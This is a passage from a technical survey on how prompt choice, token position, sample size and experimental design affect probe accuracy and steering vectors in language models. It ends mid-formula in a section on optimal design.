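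The control also shows that, for sentiment, the shorter steering prompts were worse than full reviews for detection but better for steering in two of the three models. The best AUROC fell by 0.014 to 0.025 when the directions came from the steering prompts. In Llama, the difference of means from these prompts steered more strongly than the one from full reviews (1.04 against 0.85 in log-odds), with half the side effect. In Gemma, it steered about equally well with three-quarters of the side effect. In Qwen, the side effect also shrank, but the steering effect fell by more than that would explain.

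### Why good separators can have weak effects

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* breaks the effect of a vector into three factors. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, r a vector with 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for the rest, and J the Jacobian from activations to logits. The first-order change in the concept's total probability when v is added is the covariance of r and Jv under p, which equals

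σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × corrₚ(r, Jv)

Capacity is how much the vector changes the relative logits of likely tokens. Responsiveness is small when the context already gives the concept's tokens almost no probability or nearly all of it. Alignment is positive if the concept's tokens gain probability and negative if they lose it. A probe's accuracy does not measure any of these three factors.

Capacity was scarce in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their output was sensitive to a median of 23 to 47 effective directions, about 1% of the activation dimension. Across 50 concepts, the difference of means had 26% more capacity than a linear probe of the same length.

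The study then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Both kinds of probe used the same prompts, so the ordinary probes had been putting weight on coordinates that helped classification but barely affected the output. The restricted probes often did only about as well as the difference of means.

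### The instruction-conflict experiment

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. Models were given a system message (the developer's instructions) that contradicted the user's request, for example by demanding JSON when the user wanted plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only about 10% of conflicts. A discriminant predicted which side the model would take from the activation at the last token of the prompt, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A logistic probe reached 0.92 and the difference of means 0.81. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so chance is 0.5. But a classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the style of the prompt reached 0.80, so a probe could do quite well just by recognising the kind of prompt.

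The team then tried to make the model follow the system message in four of the conflicts. They scored only coherent responses, because strong steering often produced endless repetition.

| Direction added | Share of coherent responses that followed the system message |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Discriminant, the best separator on these conflicts | 0.156 |
| Logistic probe from a single conflict, α = 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
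| Average of the four single-conflict probes, α = 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four single-conflict probes, α = 7 | 0.530 |

The direction that separated the examples best barely changed the model's behaviour when used for steering, and it introduced refusals and repetition. The average of four probes worked much better than any one of them. It also beat a single logistic probe fitted to all four conflicts, although the two directions were close in angle. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute this to the pooled fit, which the conflicts with the largest activation differences dominated. Averaging gave every conflict equal weight, which suggests that how a researcher weights groups of prompts can matter for steering, as well as which prompts they include.

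This evidence comes from one model and four conflicts, and 0.530 is the highest value across the steering strengths tested. Two of the eight combinations of conflict and role assignment did not respond to steering. The steering comparison also left out the plain difference of means, so it can't show whether that would have matched the averaged probes.

### Before and after the behaviour

The experiments so far mostly compare directions computed from the same texts. Ye and colleagues instead varied the text and the tokens from which they took activations, and kept the intervention method fixed. Their 20 targets were 11 everyday topics such as cats and coffee, seven styles such as flattery, and two others, refusal and nonsense. For each target, they built directions from 16 source prompts and tested them on generic questions, such as how to begin the day. An answer counted as a success only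 if it showed the target and was readable.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, averaging over four or five ways of computing the direction:

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Text that openly displays the behaviour was the worst source when it had no prompt. Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between activations taken just before the behaviour and those taken after it has appeared. Just before flattery, for example, the model has read an instruction to flatter and is about to write the first word of praise. A probe may detect flattery from either kind of activation, but only the earlier kind has to contain whatever leads the model to produce it.

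Each score is the best from a search over layers and strengths, but the last token of the prompt still clearly beat averaging over the answer when the team chose these settings on separate questions. Its lead over averaging across both prompt and answer is less certain. With the difference of means in Gemma, averaging across both scored 0.786, slightly above the 0.767 for the last token of the prompt. The same reversal appeared in Qwen when a second judge model rescored the outputs. Averaging over the answer alone still ranked last in every model.

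Ye and colleagues suggest that full answers sometimes work because they mix activations from before and after the behaviour. Halfway through a cheerful answer, the model has already written cheerful text and is about to write more. To separate the two, they used 16 relation-completion tasks, in which the behaviour ends as soon as it appears. For example, a model asked for the opposite of "big" has to compute "small" before writing it, and is then finished. They built "before" directions from the last token ahead of the answer and "after" directions from an average over text that included the answer. They then checked 958 items by string matching, without a judge model.

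The "before" directions steered far better in all three models, though the "after" directions had some effect. However, the two conditions differed in more than timing. The "before" prompts contained an instruction, worked examples or both, while the "after" text was only a word pair such as "big" and "small", and the two conditions used different readouts. A cleaner test would take the activation from the same instructed prompt one token before the answer and one token after it.

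A further experiment removed the component of the answer-based vectors that lay along a direction estimated from "before" activations. For vectors averaged over prompt and answer, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. The two vectors evidently shared something useful, but that is probably true of any two good vectors for the same target.

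### Tail subtraction

An activation taken just before the behaviour also reflects the chat format, the user's question and the half-written sentence. Ye and colleagues remove these with a method they call tail subtraction:

1. Write a full prompt with an instruction, three worked examples, a new question and the start of an answer. For the target "dog", the answer might break off after "I like to relax with my".
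2. Copy only the tail, which is the new question and the start of the answer.
3. Record the activation at the last token of each version and subtract the tail's from the full prompt's.
4. Average the differences over all source prompts and use the result as the steering vector.

The tail accounted for much of the activation. Its cosine with the full prompt's activation was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. Subtracting it raised success well above that of an ordinary difference of means, whose negative prompts had neutral instructions and examples:

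| Model | Mean of positive prompts | Difference of means with neutral prompts | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

Tail subtraction is a difference of means whose negative prompts match the positive ones word for word at the end, so the gain comes entirely from choosing different negatives. This choice has a drawback for anyone who wants a direction specific to the behaviour. The tail has no instruction, so the difference includes the general effect of receiving one, which is the same effect that made Xu and Sun's Kantian and utilitarian vectors nearly interchangeable. The vectors still produced their targets, but the success rates don't measure how much else they changed.

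### Is it the prompt or the position?

These results may depend mostly on where researchers read the activation, and little on the prompts. The source comparison doesn't rule this out, because adding an answer to a prompt also moves its last token. The token's position can have a large effect. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that steering towards moods was about 73% accurate when the activation came from the token that opens a header in the chat template, and 99% accurate when it came from the token that closes it.

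Ye and colleagues ran a comparison that separates the two factors. They took three kinds of prompt that stop just before the behaviour, and read each one both ways. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

| Prompt | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 48% | 40% |
| Worked examples | 21% | 26% |
| Instruction and worked examples | 55% | 46% |

Changing the position moved success by 4 to 9 points, while changing the prompt moved it by up to 34 points at the last token and 20 points under averaging. The content of the prompt had the larger effect here, but some prompts had an instruction and others had none, which is a much bigger change than rewording an instruction. The best position also depended on the prompt, since worked examples alone did better with averaging.

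The last token of an answer isn't always the best choice either. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that vectors averaged over a whole response steered a model's expressed values better than vectors from its first, middle or last five tokens.

Token position can't explain the gap between detection and steering in the other experiments. Balp-Straffon and colleagues read the last token of the prompt for all their probes. Sadeghi and Becker always read the last token of the text, which was also the first token they steered in their matched sentiment control. Detection and steering still favoured different directions.

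### What probe accuracy can and cannot select

The prompt set that gives the most accurate probe may not be the best one for steering. Finished answers would probably produce accurate probes, because the text contains the behaviour, but answers without prompts were the weakest source for steering. This is an inference from separate experiments. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* provides more direct evidence. Its probes classified values almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.95, but steered less effectively than the difference of means.

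Detection and steering also call for prompts of different breadth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). These probes detected lies told to please a user little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, and adding such lies to the training data fixed the problem. But when they steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions, the direction common to all domains reduced the model's preference for correct answers by 0.07 in log-probability, while directions specific to one domain increased it by 0.05 on average. The effects are small, and the test covered only facts, which favours directions from factual domains.

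*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests the same. It built persona vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories, and tested each on prompts of all three formats. In the model Apertus 8B, the vector built from each format worked best on test prompts of that format. A vector built from all three formats combined was not the best on any of them, though results varied widely between prompts.

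Separation can still be a useful guide. Braun found that behaviours whose examples separate well along the difference of means are also easier to steer. This helps predict which behaviours will respond to steering, but choosing a direction for one behaviour is a different problem. Directions fitted to labels can also steer. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction fitted to 200 questions by partial least squares changed the rate of correct answers in Qwen2 7B by 9.1 percentage points across the range of strengths, while a random direction changed it by −0.8 points. Partial least squares picks directions by their covariance with the label. With one component and unscaled coordinates, it gives the difference of means.

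For a detector, held-out accuracy on the target population is the right way to compare prompt sets, and the prompt pool should include every form of the behaviour that occurs in that population. Information criteria for choosing a fitted probe's training data also help, because they favour data that estimate the classifier precisely. For steering, poor separation along the difference of means is a reason to doubt a prompt set, but good separation is not enough to select one. The researcher has to add the resulting vectors to the model and compare their effects on the behaviour at the same level of side effects, using prompts like those where the vector will be used.

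## How many prompts a stable direction needs

Collecting more prompts from a fixed prompt distribution Q reduces only random error. The number needed depends on how much the activation differences vary between prompt pairs and on whether the prompts are independent draws from Q.

### The error of a mean difference

Let d₁, …, dₙ be the activation differences of n independent pairs, each with mean δ and covariance matrix Σ_d. (This differs from the within-class covariance Σ, which describes the activations themselves.) The estimated direction is v̂ = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n. Covariances of independent vectors add up, and dividing a vector by n divides its covariance by n², so

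Cov(v̂) = nΣ_d/n² = Σ_d/n

The expected squared distance between v̂ and δ is the sum of the variances of v̂'s coordinates. That sum is the trace of the matrix, the total of its diagonal:

E‖v̂ − δ‖² = tr(Σ_d)/n

The trace is the T of the earlier error formula. Halving the typical distance takes four times as many pairs.

Matching the topics lowers tr(Σ_d), which is 4 in the flattery example, where the covariance of each class's activations has a trace of 5. With n flattering and n candid answers on unrelated topics, the error would be (5 + 5)/n, so four matched pairs give the same error as ten answers of each kind on separate topics. If one class varied more than the other, equal numbers would not be the best split. The gain comes from covering the same topics in both classes, so shuffling the candid answers among the pairs does not reduce it, but a trace calculated from the shuffled pairs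 would overstate the error.

### From error to angle

For a direction, the angle usually matters more than the distance. Write v̂ = δ + e, where e is the random error. If the error spreads over many dimensions, e is nearly perpendicular to δ and its squared length is close to tr(Σ_d)/n. Then δ and e are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the cosine between v̂ and δ satisfies

cos² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + tr(Σ_d)/n) = 1/(1 + r/n), where r = tr(Σ_d)/‖δ‖²

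The ratio r compares the noise in a single pair with the signal. A cosine of 0.9 takes about 4.3r pairs, 0.95 about 9.3r and 0.99 about 49r. A researcher can estimate r from the pairs alone. Their scatter around the mean gives tr(Σ_d), and subtracting tr(Σ_d)/n from the squared length of v̂ gives ‖δ‖², since noise makes v̂ longer than δ on average.

This extra length may explain a result in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which built vectors for a "vegan" persona from different numbers of examples and tested them at steering strengths from 1 to 10. Vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from many examples kept improving at higher ones. Steering improved as the sample grew, even though the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank. If r = 31, a vector from 10 pairs is about twice as long as δ. At a strength of 1, it moves the activation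 by δ and also by 1.8 times the length of δ in irrelevant directions. If the vectors weren't rescaled to a common length, this extra length alone would make vectors from small samples damage the text at lower strengths than vectors from large samples.

### Braun's convergence test

Braun tested how many pairs are needed for a stable direction for each of his 36 behaviours. For each behaviour he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets of each size, ranging from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most behaviours the mean cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. He concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most of these datasets.

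The test makes the directions look more stable than they are, because the 500 reference pairs include the subset. Both vectors contain some of the same noise, which raises their expected inner product from ‖δ‖² to ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ_d)/500. Dividing by the two lengths gives

cos² ≈ (1 + r/500)/(1 + r/n)

A behaviour with a cosine of exactly 0.9 at n = 100 would have r ≈ 31, and its cosine with the population direction δ would be about 0.87. Both numbers are calculated from the threshold in Braun's thesis and the approximation above, and do not appear in the thesis itself. The table extends the calculations to other sample sizes. Its last column shows the result the test would give if the pairs had no consistent difference (δ = 0).

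| Pairs | Cosine with the 500-pair reference, r = 31 | Cosine with δ, r = 31 | Cosine with the reference, pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The inflation is modest at 100 pairs but matters more for stricter targets. With r = 31, a subset needs about 175 pairs to reach a cosine of 0.95 with the reference, but about 287 to reach the same cosine with δ. The behaviours that Braun found above the threshold have a smaller r and need fewer pairs.

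Comparing vectors from two samples that share no pairs avoids the problem. The expected inner product of the two vectors is ‖δ‖², so if each comes from n pairs, their cosine is about 1/(1 + r/n). The square root of that cosine estimates the cosine of either vector with δ. With r = 31, vectors from two halves of 250 pairs each would have a cosine of about 0.89 with each other and 0.94 with δ.

### Five instructions and a hundred questions

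The formula tr(Σ_d)/n assumes that the pairs are independent, but in many steering datasets they aren't. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a common method in which a language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions for each of 20 concepts. Combining every instruction pair with every question gave 500 activation differences per concept, but they all relied on the same five instruction pairs.

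A model of such a crossed layout writes the difference for instruction pair p and question q as

d_pq = δ + a_p + b_q + c_pq

where a_p is the effect of the instruction pair, b_q the effect of the question, and c_pq whatever is peculiar to the combination, called the interaction. Let σ_a², σ_b² and σ_c² be their total variances over all coordinates. Averaging over P instruction pairs and Q questions (Q here is a number) leaves an error of

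σ_a²/P + σ_b²/Q + σ_c²/(PQ)

The error from each effect shrinks only with the number of independent draws of that effect. Suppose the variances are 2 for instructions, 4 for questions and 10 for the interaction. The effective sample size in the last column is the number of independent instruction-question pairs that would give the same error.

| Layout of 500 differences | Instructions | Questions | Interaction | Total error | Effective sample size |
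|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instruction pairs × 100 questions | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 35 |
| 20 instruction pairs × 25 questions | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 57 |
| 500 instruction pairs, each with its own question | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.032 | 500 |

The naive formula gives 16/500 = 0.032 for every layout, which is correct only for the last. In the 5 by 100 layout it understates the error by a factor of 14. Adding questions to that layout cannot bring the error below 0.40, because the five instruction pairs alone contribute that much. The best full crossing with about 500 differences would use roughly 16 instruction pairs and 31 questions, for an error of 0.27. Giving every question its own instruction pair takes the same number of model runs and gives a much smaller error, but it requires writing many more instructions.

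Robertson and colleagues measured these sources of variation in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, after scaling every difference to length 1. On average, the instruction pair accounted for 16% of the variation, the question for 42% and the interaction for 42%. These shares depend partly on the number of questions and instruction pairs. A hundred questions with no real effect would account for about 20% of the variation by chance, and five instruction pairs with no real effect for less than 1%.

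Correcting for this with the standard random-effects formulas gives variance shares of about 19%, 30% and 51%. A 5 by 100 layout of 500 differences then has an effective sample size of only about 24, and the instructions cause about 90% of the random error. This is a rough calculation from averages over concepts and layers, and Robertson and colleagues don't report it. They considered the instruction effect too small to matter, partly because reweighting the five instruction pairs changed steering by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent pair lowered steering by 0.7 points. But both experiments reused the original pairs, so neither measures how far the direction would move with five new ones.

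The error includes the instruction term if the direction is supposed to represent a behaviour however a prompt asks for it. If the researcher cares only about those five instruction pairs, the term drops out, but the claim then covers only those pairs. A reliability check has to match this choice. Splitting the questions in half while keeping the same instructions in both halves leaves out the instruction error, which may be most of the total error.

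### Random examples and concept activation vectors

The most complete theory of sampling error for such directions comes from work on concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector, originally used to explain image classifiers, is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from random examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied how much the vector changes with a new draw of random examples. They showed that for the difference of means, the variance is exactly tr(Σ_z)/N, where N is the number of random examples and Σ_z is their covariance. They also proved that the variance of a penalised logistic probe falls as 1/N when N is large. The proof assumes, among other things, that the fitted vector converges to a fixed limit, that the random examples surround the concept's mean, and that extreme activations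 are rare enough.

These theorems treat the concept examples as fixed, which is reasonable when labelled examples are scarce and random ones are easy to get. A vector that barely changes with new random examples may therefore still change a good deal with new concept examples. If both samples are random and independent, the variance is tr(Σ₊)/n + tr(Σ_z)/N, where n is the number of concept examples and Σ₊ their covariance. With a trace of 5 for each class and 50 concept examples, the variance is 0.2 at N = 50 and never falls below 0.1, however large N is. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and found that using more of them also stabilised the vectors.

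Wenkmann and Garreau tested the 1/N rate on images, tables, text and image–text models, with N between 10 and 300. The difference of means followed it most closely. In one layer of a BERT sentiment classifier, its fitted variance was 2.42/N with a negligible constant. The logistic probe's fitted variance was 4.02/N + 0.121, so at N = 300 the constant made up 90% of the fitted value. A 1/N law has no constant, and the logistic theorem describes only the limit of large N. For steering, they recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as resources allow.

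### Scores that remain unstable

A score computed from a stable vector can still vary. Researchers often summarise a concept's influence with the TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score. This is the fraction of inputs in a class for which the sensitivity g·v̂ is positive, where g is the gradient of the class's logit. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this score often levelled off while the variance of the vectors kept falling.

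In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the jump at zero, where an input's vote changes from 0 to 1. Suppose the estimated sensitivity for one input is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s/√n, where n is the sample size. The probability that it is positive is then Φ(m√n/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m = 0.1s, this probability rises from 84% at n = 100 to 99.9% at n = 900, so the vote becomes almost always 1. If m = 0, the vote is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every sample size, and its variance stays at 0.25. Averaging over more inputs may not help, because all the votes use the same vector and several borderline ones can change together.

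As a remedy, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples into several groups, computing a vector and a score from each, and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller groups produce noisier vectors, so they compute one vector from all the examples. They then replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity and α sets how sharply the vote changes when S is near zero. (This α is unrelated to steering strength.) Under a Gaussian model, they derive a value of α that gives the same average score as the grouped method with no more variance.

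The same reasoning should apply to steering, though these studies didn't test it. At small strengths, the steering effect on a prompt is roughly proportional to g·v̂, so the variance of the mean effect on a fixed test set falls as 1/n. The share of anti-steerable prompts, like the TCAV score, depends only on signs. If many prompts have effects near zero, two well-estimated vectors could produce similar mean effects but noticeably different anti-steerable shares. Researchers who report this share should recompute it with several independent training samples.

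### Directional agreement

If sampling error depends on how much the pairs disagree, their disagreement might also predict how well the direction steers. Braun measures directional agreement as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the resulting vector. Under the approximation above, a single difference has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + r) with δ, and two differences have a cosine of about 1/(1 + r) with each other. Directional agreement therefore depends largely on r. With r = 31, two typical differences have a cosine of only 0.03, but the average of 250 differences has a cosine of 0.94 with δ.

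Across his 36 datasets, Braun found that higher agreement was associated with faster convergence, larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable samples. The faster convergence follows from the formula. The better steering needs another explanation, because 250 pairs are enough to estimate even a noisy direction fairly well. More plausibly, the behaviour in datasets with low agreement corresponds to different directions on different prompts, so even a perfectly estimated average suits few of them. More prompts wouldn't fix that. Discarding the pairs that disagree would raise the measured agreement but also change the population the direction represents.

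Robertson and colleagues used agreement to choose which layers to try steering. They calculated the average cosine between differences at the last token of the prompt, ranked the layers by it, and searched only the top 15. The average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score found fell from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best score barely changed on average. The restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

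Another proposed measure, granularity, is the average cosine between differences that share a question, divided by the average cosine over all pairs of differences. A high value means the direction changes from question to question. Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering score, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in that score.

Granularity fell below 1 for 10 of the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, so for those concepts, two differences that shared a question were less alike than average. In the crossed model this happens when σ_a²/5 exceeds σ_b², because a fifth of the comparisons between different questions share an instruction pair. Robertson and colleagues associate low granularity with concepts that are easy to steer, but a value well below 1 also suggests that five instruction pairs were too few to estimate the direction precisely.

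### The separation index d′

The separation index d′ (also called the discriminability index) measures how far apart the two classes are along the difference of means. It projects every activation onto that direction and divides the gap between the class averages by their typical spread:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected values, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. In the flattery example, the projected means are 38 and 18 and both variances are 74, so d′ = 20/8.6 = 2.3. Unlike directional agreement, d′ does not take the pairing into account, so variation between topics lowers it even when every pair differs in exactly the same way.

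Computing d′ from the same activations that produced the direction also inflates d′. With n examples per class, two independent classes with no real difference would still give a d′ near √(2k/n) if their scatter were spread evenly over k dimensions. For k = 60 and n = 128, that is about 0.97. Projecting fresh examples onto the direction would remove this bias.

Braun's finding that well-separated behaviours are easier to steer is based on d′. *What Can We Actually Steer?* concludes instead that separation metrics predict steering success poorly, and advises collecting more examples rather than more extreme ones. Part of its evidence is that the raw difference shrank in the vegan experiment. This doesn't count against d′, because noise averages out in larger samples whatever the behaviour.

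*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested d′ on decisions within a behaviour, starting with which layer to steer. It used five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B. A full search covered 22 layers at five strengths each. The table gives the median share of the full search's improvement recovered by steering only at the layer with the highest d′, or only at whichever of the top three layers by d′ did best on validation prompts.

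| Activations used for the direction | Top layer | Best of top three | Highest d′, range over behaviours and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% | 1.7 to 10.0 |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% | 1.2 to 6.9 |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% | 5.2 to 29.3 |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% | 0.9 to 4.0 |

d′ worked well for choosing a layer in multiple choice and mostly worked in free text too, but it does not help in choosing which tokens to use. Activations from the last prompt token had by far the highest d′ values, yet the layer where their d′ peaked was a less reliable choice than the layer where d′ peaked for activations averaged over the response. For hallucination in Llama, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised the score from 0.28 to 0.44, while steering at the best layer raised it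 to 0.97. The test sets had only 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open-ended prompts, so the medians are more informative than any single case.

Hundia and colleagues then tested whether they could use the geometry to tell if steering had worked on an individual output. They ran each steered answer back through the unsteered model and checked whether its activation fell on the positive side of the midpoint between the two class means. They compared this with the answer's actual behaviour using the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. In multiple choice, the correlation was 0.92 to 1.00 for behaviours whose highest d′ was 5 or more, except in one case where it was undefined because every steered answer showed the behaviour. For sycophancy and survival instinct, whose highest d′ was 1.7 to 2.5, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.30.

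In free text, even a very high d′ did not make the prediction reliable. Sycophancy directions from the last token of the prompt had peak d′ values of 14 to 21, yet the correlations in the three models were −0.06, 0.12 and 0.13. With about 30 prompts, chance alone can produce correlations from −0.36 to 0.36. Hundia and colleagues point out that these directions came from activations before the response began, while the test used activations from the finished response.

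That mismatch can't explain every failure. Directions averaged over responses used the same kind of activation in training and testing. For the preference for immediate rewards, their highest d′ was 4.2 to 6.3, close to the range that worked in multiple choice, but the correlation was 0.16 in Gemma and 0.00 in Llama. d′ measures separation only among the training responses, which came from models given an instruction, whereas the test responses came from steered models.

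## Optimal design for a difference of means

Random error depends on which prompts a researcher uses as well as on how many. Optimal design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose inputs, before seeing any responses, to minimise a specified error. For a behavioural direction, the inputs are prompts and the responses are activations.

### Choosing observations in advance

Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, asked how to choose observations so that "a limited number of them may give the maximum amount of knowledge". She fitted polynomial curves and looked for the design that minimises the largest standard deviation of the fitted curve anywhere in the range. According to Lohr's *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*, statisticians now call this criterion G-optimality. For a straight line, the best design puts half of the observations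 at each end of the range. Spreading them evenly requires twice as many observations for the same precision.

The best design also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Kiefer and Wolfowitz, in *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959), worked out the best design when only one coefficient matters. To estimate the cubic term of a cubic curve between −1 and 1, they place a sixth of the observations at each end and a third at each of −½ and ½. A design with equal numbers of observations at equally spaced points needs over 38% more observations to achieve the same variance.

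### Prompts as rows of a design matrix

To apply this theory to prompts, we code their attributes as numbers, for example +1 for a flattering answer and −1 for a candid one, or +1 for long and −1 for short. The linear model is then

H = XB + E

H has one row of activations per prompt. X has one row of codes per prompt, with an extra column of ones for the overall mean. Each row of B gives the effect of the corresponding column of X on every activation coordinate. E is the part of H that the coded attributes don't explain. Least squares estimates B as (X′X)⁻¹X′H, where X′ is the transpose of X.

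The behaviour row of B, written b, is the direction. The difference of means is 2b when the other attributes are balanced, because going from candid to flattering changes the code by 2. If the rows of E are independent and have the same covariance matrix Σ_E, then

E‖b̂ − b‖² = tr(Σ_E) × [(X′X)⁻¹]_bb

The last factor is the diagonal entry of (X′X)⁻¹ for the behaviour column. It is a single number whether activations have two coordinates or 4,096, and it is the only part of the error that depends on X. X′X is the information matrix of this model, up to the noise. It doesn't depend on B, so a researcher can find the best design without knowing B. Yang, Chen and Yang (2026) point out in *A-optimal Designs under Generalized Linear Models* that this is special to linear models. It does not hold for a logistic probe.

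In a classical experiment, E is mostly measurement noise, and repeating a measurement averages it out. A language model computes the same activation every time for the same prompt, so repeating a prompt adds no information. Here E comes from the names, details and phrasing that X leaves out. Replication therefore means writing new prompts with the same attributes, and the rows of E are independent only if the researcher varies the wording independently. If five instructions are reused across a hundred questions, the rows are not independent.

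### Which criterion fits a single direction

Two designs can each be better for a different row of B, so the researcher needs a rule for ranking them. Suppose a researcher has 240 prompts for estimating four directions (flattery, refusal, deception and cheerfulness), each as a difference from one shared set of neutral prompts. If every class has the same total variance T, the four standard criteria lead to these designs:

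| Criterion | What the design minimises | Neutral prompts | Prompts per behaviour | Squared error for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Average variance of the estimates | 80 | 40 | 0.038T |
| D | Volume of their joint confidence region | 48 | 48 | 0.042T |
| E | Variance of the worst-estimated combination of unit length | 120 | 30 | 0.042T |
| c | Variance of one chosen combination, here flattery alone | 120 | 120 for flattery, none for the rest | 0.017T |

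A-optimal designs minimise the trace of the inverse information matrix (X′X)⁻¹, D-optimal designs minimise its determinant, and E-optimal designs minimise its largest eigenvalue. The c criterion minimises c′(X′X)⁻¹c, where c is a vector the researcher chooses to pick out the quantity of interest.

The c criterion is suited to estimating a single direction. When c has a 1 for the behaviour column and 0 elsewhere, c′(X′X)⁻¹c is the diagonal entry in the error formula. The other criteria also depend on how precisely the effects of length, format or other behaviours are estimated, which doesn't help here unless it improves the estimate of the behaviour row. The A criterion is suited to a researcher who will use several directions equally. In the example, the neutral set does better on the A criterion because every neutral prompt improves all four estimates.

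### Eight prompts in which length follows behaviour

Suppose a researcher collects four flattering answers, three of them long, and four candid answers, three of them short. The codes for behaviour and length agree in six prompts and disagree in two, so the product of the two columns sums to 6 − 2 = 4 and their correlation is 4/8 = 0.5. Both columns are balanced against the column of ones, which leaves this part of the information matrix to invert:

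[8 4; 4 8]⁻¹ = (1/48) × [8 −4; −4 8]

(A semicolon separates the rows.) The behaviour entry is 8/48 = 1/6. It would have been 1/8 if length had been uncorrelated with behaviour, so the eight prompts give only as much information about the direction as six balanced ones. For n prompts and a correlation of ρ, the entry is 1/(n(1 − ρ²)), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

Leaving length out of the model restores the factor of 1/8 but introduces omitted-attribute bias. The expected estimate becomes b + 0.5ℓ, where ℓ is the length row of B, so half of the length effect ends up in the direction. Suppose that flattery contributes (4, 0) to the difference of means and that long answers exceed short ones by (0, 2). Three-quarters of the flattering answers are long, against a quarter of the candid ones, so the difference of means is

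(4, 0) + (¾ − ¼)(0, 2) = (4, 1)

which is 14 degrees off. Most steering studies compute a plain difference of means, so they leave out every attribute that they have not balanced.

The table gives the expected squared error of the difference of means when tr(Σ_E) = 5.

| Prompts | Length correlated and omitted | Length correlated and included | Length balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.50 | 3.33 | 2.50 |
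| 80 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 800 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With eight prompts, adjusting for length barely helps, because the added variance nearly cancels the reduction in bias. With 80 prompts, bias accounts for most of the error in the unadjusted difference.

### Factorial balance and blocking

A balanced factorial design uses every combination of the attributes, with the same number of prompts for each. Here that means two long flattering answers, two short flattering ones, two long candid ones and two short candid ones. The columns of X are then orthogonal, so X′X is 8 times the identity matrix. The variance factor is 1/8, and leaving length out of the model does not bias the estimated direction. No other set of eight prompts coded ±1 can have a smaller variance factor, because the behaviour entry of (X′X)⁻¹ is never smaller than 1/n.

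A theorem shows how to repair an unbalanced set. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that the D criterion and Smith's criterion have the same optimal designs. If M = X′X/n and x is the row of codes for a possible prompt, a design is optimal exactly when

x′M⁻¹x ≤ k

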